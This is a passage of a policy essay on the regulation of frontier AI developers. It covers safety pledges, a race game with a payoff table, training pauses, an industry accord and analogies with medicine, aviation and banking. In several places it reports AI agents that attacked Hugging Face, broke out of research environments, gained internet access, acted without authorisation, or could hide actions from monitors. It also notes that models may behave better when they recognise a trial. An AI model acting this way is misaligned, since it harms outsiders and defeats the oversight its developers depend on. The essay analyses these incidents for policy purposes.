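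Such evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them says OpenAI's staff are now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. A law protecting employees who talk to evaluators would help evaluators more than additional on-site access.

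### Promises in a race

Even without a law, a developer can promise to be careful, but it may then lose business to a careless competitor. Suppose each of two large firms can pause its training to take the $2 billion precaution, which saves it $5 billion on average. If only one pauses, $10 billion of its business moves to the other. The table shows what a firm gains, in billions of dollars, compared with neither pausing.

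| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | 3 | −7 |
| Firm continues | 10 | 0 |

Each firm in the table does better to continue, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both paused. A fine of more than $7 billion for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar argument on 30 November when they called for common safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they did not mention government involvement. Another promise would not solve the problem for the firms in the table, because each would still do better to continue.

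Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the table's terms, the company now promises to pause only when it would lose little business by doing so. The new promise is more believable than the old one, but it offers the public least when the race is closest. The change also shows that a voluntary commitment does little to bind the company that made it.

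Yet Anthropic did slow down in November. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time. The company plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

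Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason why good behaviour might pay. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the table, a firm that pauses alone would have to gain more than $7 billion from its reputation to make up for the business it lost. A better reputation might cover the cost of an inexpensive practice, such as publishing test results, but is less likely to cover that of a long pause. Amodei admits that being ahead, which helps Anthropic influence others, also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that recruits may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

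OpenAI paused training in response to incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays, and says expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the covered models by about 20%. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Altman and Brockman later said the pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

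So developers will give up some business for safety, contrary to the simplest version of the model. But OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

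On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which turns several of these practices into joint promises. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

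CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to dates at a meeting on 3 December. They are to hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but each company will write its own standards, and whether they are high enough is a matter of judgement.

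A binding limit would need something outsiders could measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit for their models until they can monitor them better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that laboratories test perplexity on different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the figure. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more capable model than its competitors. Pachocki wants to combine several measures for this reason.

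### What regulators of AI can't take for granted

Disclosure rules work for a factory because it can measure what comes out of its chimney, but they can't make an AI developer report what it doesn't know about its own system. Pachocki expects that new abilities might appear when perplexity falls to a certain range, and says he doesn't know which. In September, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and the agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. Even if that gap closed completely, the evaluators and the company might still miss the same danger.

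Rivalry between countries creates a gap between national and global interests, like the one between a firm's interests and society's. Suppose a quarter of the victims of the $1,000 billion disaster would live in the country that regulates the developer. The precaution saves that country $1.25 billion on average, so a government that cared only about its own residents would not require the firm to spend $2 billion on it. The government would be even less willing if it feared that a rival country would gain from the delay. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. People in most other countries have no say in either government's decision.

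Rules also take time. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, published their first draft on 4 June 2026. They had not yet introduced the FRONTIER Act when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by mid-September no part of the original package had reached the House floor. Companies can act faster, as OpenAI's pauses show, but they decide when to act.

Governments have regulated medicines, aircraft and banks for decades without fully understanding them. A medicines regulator, for example, makes a company produce new evidence by running trials, starting with a few volunteers, and keeps the drug off the market until the results are good enough. AI regulators could copy much of this by requiring evidence before release and letting a system's use grow in stages. The method is less reliable for AI because some models might recognise a trial and behave better in it. A drug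 trial also endangers mainly its volunteers, whereas AI agents can affect outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Aviation shows how much regulators can learn from accidents. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. American regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, which is a reason to doubt that auditors chosen by an AI developer would be enough. Still, grounding the planes stopped the losses. An AI regulator can learn in the same way from systems that make contained mistakes and that people can switch off. It can't count on doing so if a system has spread copies of itself or if the first accident is very large.

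Banking comes closest to the limited-liability example, because a bank's owners can profit from risks that fall partly on depositors and taxpayers. Regulators make banks fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, so that the owners bear losses first. An equivalent rule for the $100 billion developer would require its owners to have $400 billion at stake, which few could manage. Bank supervision also failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, and governments tightened the rules only afterwards.

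Banking offers a precedent for rival countries agreeing on a common standard, but the agreement took years. Central banks set up a committee in Basel at the end of 1974, and it produced its first international rule on bank capital in 1988. Amodei and Pachocki are asking for restraint on models that developers expect to train within the next year or two.
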